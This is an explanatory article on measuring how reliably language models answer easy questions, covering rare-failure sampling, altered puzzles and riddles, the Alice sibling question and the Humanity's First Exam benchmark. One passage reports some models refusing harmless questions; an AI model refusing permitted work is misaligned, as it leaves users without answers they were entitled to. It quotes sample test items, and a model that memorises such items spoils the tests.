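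Even someone who tried 2/7 would probably have seen a right answer. When a vote of eight or more runs decided its answer, gpt-oss failed on at most 0.142% of all the ball questions. One question in 31 contains 2/7 in that position, so the model must have got more than 95% of those right. The fraction makes a failure much more likely, but other numbers in the question matter too.

### Steering the sample towards failures

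If failures cluster, a tester can find more of them by asking more questions like the ones the model has already failed. The difficulty is that such a sample exaggerates the failure rate. Kim and colleagues dealt with both points by using the cross-entropy method, an established technique for estimating the probability of rare events, such as the failure of an engineering component. It works as follows:

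1. The software fills the slots in a template at random, with every value equally likely, and puts the resulting questions to the model.
2. It keeps the questions that the model got wrong.
3. For each slot, it calculates how common each value is among the failures, and makes the common values more likely in the next sample.
4. It repeats these steps. Kim and colleagues used ten rounds, and in each round moved the probabilities a tenth of the way towards the pattern in the failures.
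5. It mixes in some ordinary random questions, between 10% and 50% of the total, so that every possible question keeps some chance of appearing.
6. It estimates the failure rate from the new sample, giving each failure a weight that corrects for the uneven sampling.

If P(z) is the probability of question z in ordinary random sampling, Q(z) is its probability in the shifted sampling, and M is the number of questions asked, then

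estimated failure rate = (the sum of P(z) ÷ Q(z) over all failed questions) ÷ M

If the shifted sampling makes a question five times as likely, a failure on that question counts as only a fifth of a failure. The software applies the same correction in step 3 from the second round on, since a value could otherwise look risky just because it had come up more often.

In an invented example, each question contains one of ten equally likely fractions, and a model fails on 1% of the questions with 2/7 and 0.04% of the others. Its true failure rate is therefore 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.04% = 0.136%. In an ordinary sample, nearly three quarters of the failures would be on questions with 2/7. With Kim and colleagues' settings, ten rounds would raise the share of questions with 2/7 from a tenth to about half. The table shows what a tester would then expect from 10,000 questions.

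| | Questions with 2/7 | All other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share in ordinary sampling | 10% | 90% |
| Share in shifted sampling | 50% | 50% |
| Questions asked | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Failures | 50 | 2 |
| Weight of each failure | 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 |
| Weighted failures | 10 | 3.6 |

Weighting the results gives the true failure rate of 13.6 in 10,000. Without weights, the estimate would be 52 in 10,000, nearly four times too high.

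The shifted sample contains 52 failures, while an ordinary one would contain about 14. Ordinary sampling would still need only about 1.6 times as many questions to be equally precise, because the two failures without 2/7 have large weights and their number depends heavily on luck. If every failure involved 2/7, ordinary sampling would need five times as many questions.

### How much the method saved

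Kim and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. The next table gives some of their estimated failure rates and how many times more questions ordinary sampling needed for the same precision.

| Model | Problem | Votes | Failure rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Harvesting fruit | 16 | 0.0953% | 156 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Length of fish | 16 | 0.0614% | 16 times |
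| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Length of fish | 16 | 0.0328% | 5.3 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | Length of fish | 16 | 0.0254% | 3.8 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rolling dice | 16 | 7.21% | 1.9 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Popping corn | 16 | 2.59% | none |

The saving of 156 times is far above the rest, most of which were between about 1 and 10 times. The clustering figures for that case imply that nearly all the failures involved a single product, apparently 35 × 43, which comes up in only one question in 540. Almost all randomly sampled questions therefore involve other products. On the popcorn problem, Gemini's failures were more common and more spread out, so there was little to gain from steering the sample.

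These savings are also somewhat optimistic. The templates had few enough versions that the researchers could run the models on all of them first, then simulate many tests from the stored answers and compare the estimates with the full results. They then reported the most efficient of the settings that gave reliable error bars. A tester without stored answers would have to choose the settings in advance. Each question also takes one run per vote, so testing a million questions with 16 votes each takes 16 million runs.

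### Comparing models that are both above 99.9%

On the fish template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of questions and Qwen on 0.0614%, so Qwen failed about 2.4 times as often. The error bars are narrow enough to rule out chance. The difference would be hard to detect with an ordinary benchmark. If both models answered 1,000 of these questions, there would be about a 42% chance that neither made a mistake.

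The two models also made different kinds of errors. The template asks what percentage of a large sea animal's length the smaller fish attached to it make up. Qwen tended to get the division wrong, for example by giving 319 ÷ 1,276 as 0.2475 when it is exactly 0.25. gpt-oss sometimes miscopied a number, for example by changing a whale's length from 1,920 feet to 192, and so answered 100% instead of 10%.

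This result doesn't show that gpt-oss is more reliable in general. On a template about placing eggs, olives or almonds on trays, plates or tables, Qwen had no failures with 16 votes, while gpt-oss failed on 0.161% of questions.

The failure rates also depend on the number of votes. On the harvest problem, Gemini's failure rate was 0.87% with four votes and 0.0953% with 16. Most people ask a chatbot a question only once, so they would probably see a higher failure rate than either of these.

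### Failures the method can't find

The method needs some failures to learn from. If the first samples contain none, the software keeps sampling at random and saves no computation. In 9 of the 27 combinations of model and template, the models made no errors in about 100,000 questions with eight votes, and Kim and colleagues left these combinations out of their main comparison. So the method has not yet worked where failures are rarest, which is also where ordinary sampling takes the most computation.

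The researchers tested no frontier models because of the cost, so the study doesn't show whether the errors of GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 cluster in the same way. It seems plausible that they do, since the clusters became tighter as failures became rarer, but a stronger model may have too few failures for the software to find a pattern.

If there are several separate clusters and the early samples catch only one, later samples will concentrate on it, and only the random questions from step 5 are likely to reveal the others. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes similar instability in engineering problems. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid learning a new sampling distribution. They let a model write the beginnings of many answers, then put more of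 the remaining effort into those that seem likely to end in a failure. However, they tested this on safety-related tasks, not on simple questions.

No sampling method can find a failure that occurs only on questions its templates can't generate. The ball template uses only fractions with denominators up to 10, so it can't show whether gpt-oss also has trouble with 2/11, no matter how many questions it generates.

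## Familiar puzzles with a changed detail

Someone testing whether a model can reason may well try a famous puzzle, because it is easy to remember and its answer is easy to check. But the puzzle and its solution probably appear many times in the model's training text, so a right answer may come from memory. The tester can check this by changing a detail so that the puzzle becomes trivial and the well-known answer becomes wrong.

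One puzzle starts with 100 closed lockers in a row. The first person opens them all, the second closes every second locker, and the third changes every third one, opening it if it's closed and closing it if it's open. This goes on until 100 people have walked past. Each locker changes once for every number that divides its own number. Locker 12 changes six times (for 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12), so it ends up closed. Only square numbers have an odd number of divisors, so the ten lockers left open are 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100.

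In the altered version, only the first two people walk past. The second person closes every other locker, so 50 stay open, and solving the puzzle doesn't require thinking about divisors. A model that follows the original will still answer 10. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Gemini model did this.

### Making 97 puzzles trivial

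Malek and colleagues altered 97 well-known puzzles, changing as little of the text as possible, and had people grade ten models' answers. The table shows six of the models. The last column shows how many of the wrong answers to altered puzzles contained assumptions or steps from the original puzzle or its solution.

| Model | Originals right | Altered versions right | Errors with traces of the original |
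|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 73 of 80 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 63 of 78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 37 of 50 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 32 of 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 30 of 36 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | not measured |

All ten models did worse on the trivial versions, by between 13.4 and 61.9 percentage points. (The paper's text gives smaller gaps, which don't match its own table.)

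Some of the wrong answers contradict themselves. In one puzzle, four people with supplies have to cross a river in a boat that carries 100 kg, which the altered version raises to 300 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the load, got 290 kg, noted that this was within the limit, and still concluded that they needed five crossings. In another altered puzzle, two ducks are in front of a chicken, two are behind it and one is to its left. o1 counted three ducks instead of five, explaining that the chicken was a duck nicknamed "Chicken".

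A model might fail on an altered puzzle because it can't solve it or because the famous original misleads it. To separate these explanations, the researchers disguised 64 of the altered puzzles by changing the setting but keeping the logic. In one original puzzle, when two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to a third colour. Starting with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, they can never all become the same colour. In the altered version, which has 15 purple and 15 yellow, they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. The disguised version replaces the chameleons with football fans who switch teams.

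All nine models in this comparison did better on the disguised puzzles than on the altered ones. GPT-4o scored 52% rather than 33%, o1 59% rather than 50%, and o3 80% rather than 75%. Resemblance to a famous puzzle therefore seems to cause some of the errors. But o1 got 41% of the disguised puzzles wrong, and their answers were supposed to be obvious, so memory of the famous versions is unlikely to explain all the errors.

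The selection of puzzles probably exaggerates both effects. The instructions for writing altered puzzles were to check that large models still got them wrong, and to try another change if the models got them right. The scores therefore don't show how often models fail on altered puzzles in general. For the disguised versions, the researchers instead asked a model to rewrite each puzzle and tried again if the same model couldn't solve the result, which favours puzzles that are easy for models.

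Even with this selection, o3 did about as well on the 64 altered puzzles (75%) as on their originals (73%).

### Tasks that grow longer

Memorization is less of a problem when a program generates the questions. Malek and colleagues also generated tasks whose length they could increase. In the simplest, a model had to count how often certain words, or one character, appeared in a paragraph from Wikipedia. The table gives pass@5, a generous measure that counts a question as correct if the model answered it correctly at least once in five runs. Each figure is based on 20 questions. Short paragraphs were 50 to 150 words long and long ones 150 to 400, presuming the lengths were given in words.

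| What to count | Paragraph | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | Short | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| One word | Long | 100% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Three words | Short | 85% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Three words | Long | 50% | 50% | 55% | 95% |
| Six words | Short | 75% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Six words | Long | 30% | 40% | 35% | 95% |
| One character | Short | 15% | 30% | 5% | 100% |
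| One character | Long | 15% | 25% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-4o could count one word in a long paragraph but usually failed when it had to keep track of six. Even o1 scored below 40% when counting three or more words in paragraphs of length 2,000 or more. o3, reported only in the paper's appendix, scored at least 95% on all the word counts in the table. It did worse at counting characters, scoring 80% in short paragraphs and 45% in long ones.

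The researchers attribute the poor results on characters to tokens. However, the program always chose one of the ten most common characters in the paragraph, which could easily appear dozens of times, so larger counts might explain much of the difference.

Accuracy also fell with length on the other tasks. In one, o1 had to pick which of four sets of values made a logical formula true, so guessing would give 25%. It was right at least 98% of the time on the shallowest formulas but at most 43% on the most deeply nested ones. On word problems that required longer chains of deductions, its pass@5 fell from 100% to 35%. On the largest travel-planning problems, which required visiting eight of 20 cities within a budget, o1 solved 75% and GPT-4o solved none.

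Malek and colleagues argue that these tasks become more tedious without becoming harder, and that small risks of error at each step add up. But they didn't test people, many of whom would also lose count of the letter e in a 400-word paragraph. Counting one word in a short paragraph is a better test for simple failures, and the models were already good at it.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

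Small changes can matter even in questions that aren't famous puzzles. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has, then asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too.

They asked the question with four sets of numbers, at least 30 times each. GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Trying only one version would have misled a tester, as with the lists of ten and eleven nouns. Over all four versions, GPT-4 answered correctly 48.0% of the time on average, GPT-4o 58.9% and Claude 3 Opus 50.7%. Most other models were below 40%, and some were never right.

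Similar swings occurred whether the prompt asked for careful thought or only the answer. The numbers may not be the only cause, because the two versions also mention brothers and sisters in a different order. Four versions are too few to separate these effects, and Nezhurina and colleagues call the lack of variety a key limitation.

To check that the models could handle the parts of the problem, the researchers kept the opening but asked easier questions:

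- How many brothers does Alice's sister have?
- How many siblings does Alice have?
- How many girls are there in total?

Models that had nearly always failed the original question did well on these, and the large swings mostly disappeared. The question about girls is the most informative control. It has the same answer as the original and also requires counting Alice, so the models could do the sum and knew that Alice was a girl. They had trouble working out who the brother's sisters were.

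Another version of the puzzle avoids the objection that Alice and her brother might have different half-sisters. It replaces siblings with friends and states that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. The swings in performance remained with this version.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, got the original question right nearly every time. It did much worse on a new version that gives the number of Alice's sisters and the number of her brother Bob's brothers, then asks how many brothers Alice has. The researchers suspect that the original question, which they had published in May, had leaked into the model's training data. When they trained a small Llama model on the original question, it went from almost always wrong to almost always right on that question, but still did badly on the new version. A leak could therefore explain Claude's results,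 but the question had been public for only a few weeks when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Reasoning models did better on the whole. DeepSeek R1 averaged 58.8% on the version about friends, compared with 97.3% on MATH-500, a benchmark of advanced school mathematics, and its accuracy still varied widely with the numbers. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were steadier and averaged above 70% across the friends version and two harder ones. On a harder version about circles of colleagues, o1-preview still ranged from below 60% to above 80% when only one number changed, though chance could explain a gap of that size with only 30 runs per version.

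### Whether trick questions are fair

Someone who reads the locker puzzle with most of the people missing might assume the writer left something out, and answer the original to be helpful. A model could be doing the same. We can't tell from the disguised puzzles whether it is, because a model that corrects apparent mistakes would also do better when there is no famous original to restore.

The models' explanations are better evidence. A person who suspected a misprint would probably mention it, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted the 300 kg limit and then ignored it. Instructions can also discourage a model from correcting a supposed misprint. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested models on 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles. They told five small open models not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions about missing information. Accuracy rose by only 5 to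 10 percentage points, and the best of the five, a Qwen model, still got 44% wrong.

People fall for trick questions too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer two, although the ark was Noah's. A fair test therefore needs a human comparison, and *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) includes one. The researchers took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

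They gave the riddles to nine models, ten times each, and to 100 people, who each answered six of them on paper with no time limit.

| | Original riddles right | Altered riddles right |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

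Most people found the altered riddles easy, so impossible questions can't explain the models' errors. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers left out answers from people who already knew a riddle, while the models had clearly seen many of them. A person who knows the original by heart might also give the old answer without reading to the end.

To measure memorization, Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. But memorization doesn't make the error inevitable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the riddles almost verbatim, yet Gemini did far better on the altered ones.

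It is also reasonable to expect a trick in a question that sounds like a riddle. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still didn't check whether these questions needed one. That describes the behaviour fairly, but some of the questions are very odd without the trick. One asks what you call a fly with wings, and the right answer is "a fly".

### Errors made by the test

Careless wording can create apparent failures, as it did with many of the "irrelevant" clauses in GSM-Symbolic. In one of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' altered riddles, a dog crosses a river on a hot day without wetting its fur or using the bridge. The intended answer is evidently that the dog is bald, so the riddle has a new trick instead of being easy. The researchers rewrote 43 of their more open-ended puzzles to narrow the possible answers. For this one, they asked whether it is more likely that the river is frozen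 or that the dog is bald.

Marking is another source of error. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer to most riddles, but found that others were logically valid. For example, the answer that the cowboy's horse is called Sunday and that he left on a Monday is odd but not wrong. They accepted such answers for the figures in the table, and stricter marking led to the same conclusions. A Claude model marked the answers, and its decisions agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 240.

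Automatic marking worked much less well for Malek and colleagues. When they used models to mark the altered puzzles, the markers appear to have rejected between 12% and 80% of the correct answers, depending on which model did the marking and which gave the answers. This is a good reason to rely on human marking, as they did for their main results. One score on their generated tasks also looks suspicious. DeepSeek R1 had to pick the negation of a logical formula from four options, and was right 15% of the time on the simplest formulas but 68% to 82% of the time on the most complex. Guessing would give 25%, so the low score probably comes from the format of R1's answers or the way the program read them.

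### Which of these failures remain

Counting one word in a paragraph was already easy for the best models of early 2025. The strongest reasoning models of that period were also fairly reliable on simple versions of the Alice question. Newer models may have seen the question in training, so a correct answer to the published wording now proves little.

Models still struggled with altered riddles in 2026, at least when answering without reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues report using no reasoning mode, so their results don't show how GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 would do with reasoning on. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning helps, since the reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of their altered puzzles and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. But these are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

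Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 97 altered puzzles or the Alice versions on GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The misread puzzles in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that recent models still make this kind of error.

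## Humanity's First Exam: easy questions asked repeatedly

Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* on November 24, 2026. It is the fullest public test so far of how the leading models handle easy questions. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 544 questions, more than half of them with pictures, and judged the models mainly on whether they answered a question correctly every time it was asked.

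### From viral posts to 544 questions

The researchers started from the viral blunders that inspired the test and assembled a pilot set of 500 questions from social media, public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams. Many questions needed several skills at once, so a wrong answer didn't show which skill was missing. The researchers then sorted the pilot set more finely and identified 23 single skills, such as counting objects, editing a string of characters, and tracking where something is after a series of moves.

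Humanity's First Exam starts from new questions, called seeds, written for each skill. Each seed has four variants, made by changing names, the order of clauses or details of a picture. A seed and its variants form a family. The table shows how the collection shrank.

| Stage | Families | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete families of five | 315 | 1,575 |
| At least three of four people solved the seed | 251 | 1,255 |
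| No serious flaw in the questions or answer key | 136 | 680 |
| One variant dropped from each family | 136 | 544 |

Of the 251 families that people found easy enough, 115 had an ambiguous question, a wrong reference answer or a similar defect. Evidently, it is difficult to write easy questions whose answers are indisputable. Removing the defective families eliminated three skills entirely, including arithmetic with dates, and left 20 skills.

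Some variants differ from their seed question in more than wording. One seed shows a sentence in coloured letters and asks for the colour of the second letter in every word. Its variants use new pictures and ask about the third letter of each word, every vowel, or the second consonant of each word. A model that gets the seed right and the last variant wrong may have misidentified the consonants, a step the seed doesn't require.

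### Sixteen right answers in a row

Each model answered each question six times, without tools and with its maker's default sampling settings. The researchers calculated three scores for a question:

- pass@1 is the share of runs that were right.
- pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four runs is right.
- pass^4 is the chance that all four are right.

They estimated the last two by imagining that someone picks four of the six runs at random. If c of the six were right, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then

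pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

pass^4 = C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

There are 15 ways to choose four runs from six. If one run was wrong, only five of those choices avoid it, so pass^4 drops to 1/3. If two runs were wrong, only one choice avoids both, so pass^4 drops to 1/15.

The family scores combine four questions. Family pass@4 is the chance of at least one right answer in 16 runs, four on each question. Family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 are right, calculated by multiplying the four questions' pass^4 scores. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two the Family Reliability Gap. With one run per question, family pass@1 is the chance of at least one right answer in four runs, and family pass^1 is the chance that all four are right.

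In the invented results below, three models answer the same family.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of six on each question | 6, 6, 6, 0 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 6, 6, 6, 5 |
| pass@1 | 75% | 83% | 96% |
| pass@4 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| pass^4 | 75% | 33% | 83% |
| Family pass@4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Family pass^4 | 0% | 1% | 33% |

Model A always fails one question, and Model B answers each question incorrectly once. Model C makes one mistake in 24 runs but scores only 33% on the strictest measure.

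Press reports have described this score loosely. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, explains it as one question asked many times and leaves out the variants. The article also concludes that the best model fails about one easy question in thirteen, but that is the rate for families. For single questions, the best model's pass^4 was 97.5%, so it failed about one in 40.

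### How the leading models did

The table gives results for eight of the 18 models, each on the highest reasoning setting that the researchers tested.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^4 | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 100% | 83.4% |
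| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The top five models overall, listed first in the table, got 96% to 98% of single answers right and succeeded at least once in every family, but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

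Much of this drop comes from requiring all 16 runs to be correct. The top five models were wrong in about 3.1% of runs. If errors were independent and equally likely in every run, these models would get all 16 right only 60% of the time. They did much better than that because their errors were concentrated on a few questions.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the extreme case. Its scores imply that it got about 11 of the 544 questions wrong in all six runs and was almost perfect on the rest, so asking it again would rarely have changed the result. Its score falls from 97.5% to 92.4% when questions are grouped in families of four, because one wrong answer fails the whole family. By contrast, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, was erratic. It got 83.6% of the questions right at least once in four tries, but only 52.6% right all four times.

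Newer models score far higher than their recent predecessors. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, reached 54.2% on family pass^4, and Claude Fable rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2.

The exact ranking is less certain. GPT-6.2 Sol leads Gemini 4 Neon by one or two families, each worth 0.7 points, and the margin of error is 4.3 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and more than 5 for the two models behind it.

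Refusals also affect the ranking a little. Anthropic's models sometimes declined to answer a harmless question, and Kelly and colleagues counted that as a failure. A refusal does fail the user, but it doesn't show that the model can't answer the question. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of runs. Its family score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% if its refusals and the few answers cut off by a length limit were counted as correct.

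### Do ordinary benchmarks hide these errors?

Kelly and colleagues blame benchmarks built to find the upper limit of ability, which give credit for a single success, sometimes the best of several tries. A model can therefore rise in the rankings while remaining unreliable on easy tasks. They think this matters most when software acts unsupervised, because one basic mistake can ruin a long job. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and errors are independent, a 23-step job is more likely to fail than succeed.

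The results support part of this argument. The 12 best models all scored at least 99.3% on family pass@4, so that measure barely separates GPT-6.2 Astra from Claude Opus 5.5, although they are 29.4 points apart on family pass^4.

But few benchmarks are as lenient as family pass@4, which requires only one right answer in 16. A program that guessed among five options would have a 97% chance of passing. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning switched off scored 89.2% on this measure, but 0.9% when every answer had to be right. A score near 100% is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the models rarely lack the necessary skills. Stronger evidence is that most of the failing families contain three questions that the model always gets right.

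GPT-6.2 Astra scores 6.6 points higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on this test even by ordinary single-answer accuracy. Standard benchmarks seem to have missed these errors mainly because they don't include such easy questions. Repeating the questions reveals the most about the weaker models, whose answers vary more between runs.

### Errors with pictures

An AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% of them to visual perception. The largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the sorting and attributed 72% to visual perception. Of 303 miscounts, 173 were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. Objects that partly hid each other, such as keys bunched on a ring, repeatedly caused errors.

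The 73% mostly reflects the weaker models, which made most of the mistakes. The two lowest-ranked models gave a third of the wrong answers, while the top five together gave only about 9%. Pictures also appear in 58% of the questions. Still, every model did worse on families with pictures, with a gap in family pass^4 of 8 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46 points for Claude Fable 5.1.

On text, by contrast, mistakes in carrying out a simple procedure usually came from the small, fast models. In 42 of 132 such cases, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

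Users may be more likely to catch a wrong answer that comes with a warning. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of their failures, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. With the second AI judge, the figure for Anthropic's models was 26%, still higher than for the others. Nobody labelled correct answers for hedging, so Anthropic's models may hedge more often in general.

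### What extra reasoning did

The next table compares family pass^4 at low reasoning and the highest reasoning setting tested. The first category covers mostly text-based tasks, such as sums, sorting, editing strings and obeying odd instructions.

| Model | Mathematics and symbols, low | Mathematics and symbols, highest | Vision, low | Vision, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
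| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% | 97.5% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.8% | 97.5% | 81.8% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5% | 93.3% | 62.1% | 47.9% |

Reasoning greatly improved some models' results on symbols but did little for vision. Averaged over the 18 models, it added 28.5 points on questions with unusual constraints but only 1.9 points on counting objects in pictures, probably because writing out steps can't correct a detail that the model misread in the picture. Gemini 4 Hydrogen lost 14 points on vision, though chance may account for some of the loss because that category has only 51 families.

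Extra reasoning seems to have made GPT-6.2 Astra more consistent, without helping it solve many new questions. It got 97.9% of the questions right at least once in four runs on both reasoning settings, but the share it got right in all four runs rose from 90.7% to 97.5% with extra reasoning.

A little reasoning often produced most of the improvement. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, scored 8.0% on family pass^4 without reasoning, 36.6% on the low setting and 44.7% on the high setting.

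### Questions chosen because models fail them

The researchers kept only seeds that at least one of five older models had failed. They then kept only variants that at least one of those five models or two newer ones had failed. When they later cut each family from five questions to four, they removed a flawed variant if there was one, and otherwise the redundant variant that models had found easiest.

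These choices could greatly raise the failure rate. Suppose a model fails on one in a thousand everyday easy questions, and half of those failures fall on the 2% of questions that some older model also fails. On a test made only from that 2%, the model would fail 2.5% of the time, 25 times its everyday rate. The real ratio is unknown. Kelly and colleagues say that the questions aren't a fair sample of what people ask.

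The researchers selected questions using the errors of seven earlier models, three from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Sixteen of the 18 models tested came out after they had finished writing questions, so those models' own errors didn't affect the selection. But if new models inherit weaknesses from older ones by the same company, the test is harder on Google's and Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's, which score highest. The published scores don't show how large this effect is.

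Different companies' models also tended to fail on the same questions. In 83 of the 122 families where at least two models failed, a single question accounted for at least half of the failed runs. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. That question produced 78 failures in 108 runs, while the family's other three questions together produced 11.

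That variant may expose a weakness that nearly all models share, or it may be a bad question. The researchers checked the family by hand and found nothing wrong with it. But the people in the human comparison answered only the seeds, so nobody measured how many would have failed the variant. One faulty question can make every model fail a whole family, and ten such questions in different families would limit a perfect model's score to 92.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% could therefore be closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

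### How people compare

Across all 544 questions, the 12 best models were right in 91.2% to 97.8% of single runs. The people got 90.8% of the final seeds right, so the models did at least as well on single answers.

No people took the strict test given to the models. If errors were independent, a person with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. People might do better than that, because they would remember their earlier answers and because some are more careful than others. Still, the results give no reason to think an average person would reach 92.4%. The strict score measures models against perfection, which is a reasonable standard for software but higher than people meet.

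SimpleBench, an older test, gives similar results. It has more than 200 multiple-choice text questions, including trick questions, and nine people averaged 83.7% on it. Its makers wrote on its website that people outperformed every tested model, including a Claude Fable model at 81.9%, but they have since crossed that statement out.

People and models also differed in which categories were harder. On the original 315 seeds, people scored lowest on mathematics and symbols, at 76%, and highest on vision, at 84%. On the seeds that survived, the 18 models averaged 98% on mathematics and symbols and 83% on vision. Some human errors were basic. Three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened, and three of four missed or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

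The selection of questions probably exaggerates this contrast. The collection includes only questions that at least one model on the panel failed to answer correctly. Models seldom fail at simple sums, so the mathematics questions that got in were probably the more awkward ones, which people sometimes get wrong too. Within the final set, models averaged 89% accuracy on the seeds that all four people solved and 93% on those that three solved, so a tester can't use human agreement to predict which of these questions a model will miss.

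### Google's part in the test

Google sells some of the models it tested. Its researchers chose the questions, made most of the pictures with Gemini and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark the answers. Each of these choices could have unintentionally helped Google's models. The results don't suggest that they helped much, since OpenAI's models took the first two places and also scored highest on questions with pictures.

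Claude Fable 5.2, a model from outside the company, reviewed the answers marked wrong and judged that about 3% of them might have been right. The review covered only those answers, so it couldn't catch wrong answers that Gemini had accepted.

Google has published 112 of the questions, about 20%, and keeps the other 432 private so that they don't end up in training data. This precaution is sensible, because the published Alice puzzle may have leaked into Claude's training within weeks. The public part contains 28 families, chosen to cover the test's skills and levels of difficulty, and models rank in nearly the same order on it as on the whole test (a correlation of 0.97). Outsiders can use it to inspect the style of the questions and check the marking, but it is too small for a precise score, since each family is worth 3.6 points. For the private questions, they have to rely on Google's own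 checks and trust it to keep those questions out of Gemini's training.

### A prize for new failures

Alongside the test, Google opened a contest on Kaggle, its website for data science competitions, where the public can submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. According to Rojas's *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (2026), entries close on December 15, and the prizes are $50,000 worth of Kaggle merchandise. The winning questions should help shape later versions of the exam.

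The contest is a good use of ad hoc testing, though its entries can't be used to calculate a failure rate. New questions will also make scores harder to compare over time. If each version of the exam contains whatever the latest models get wrong, scores could stay flat or fall even while models improve. To measure progress, Google would have to keep testing models on the original 544 questions as well.
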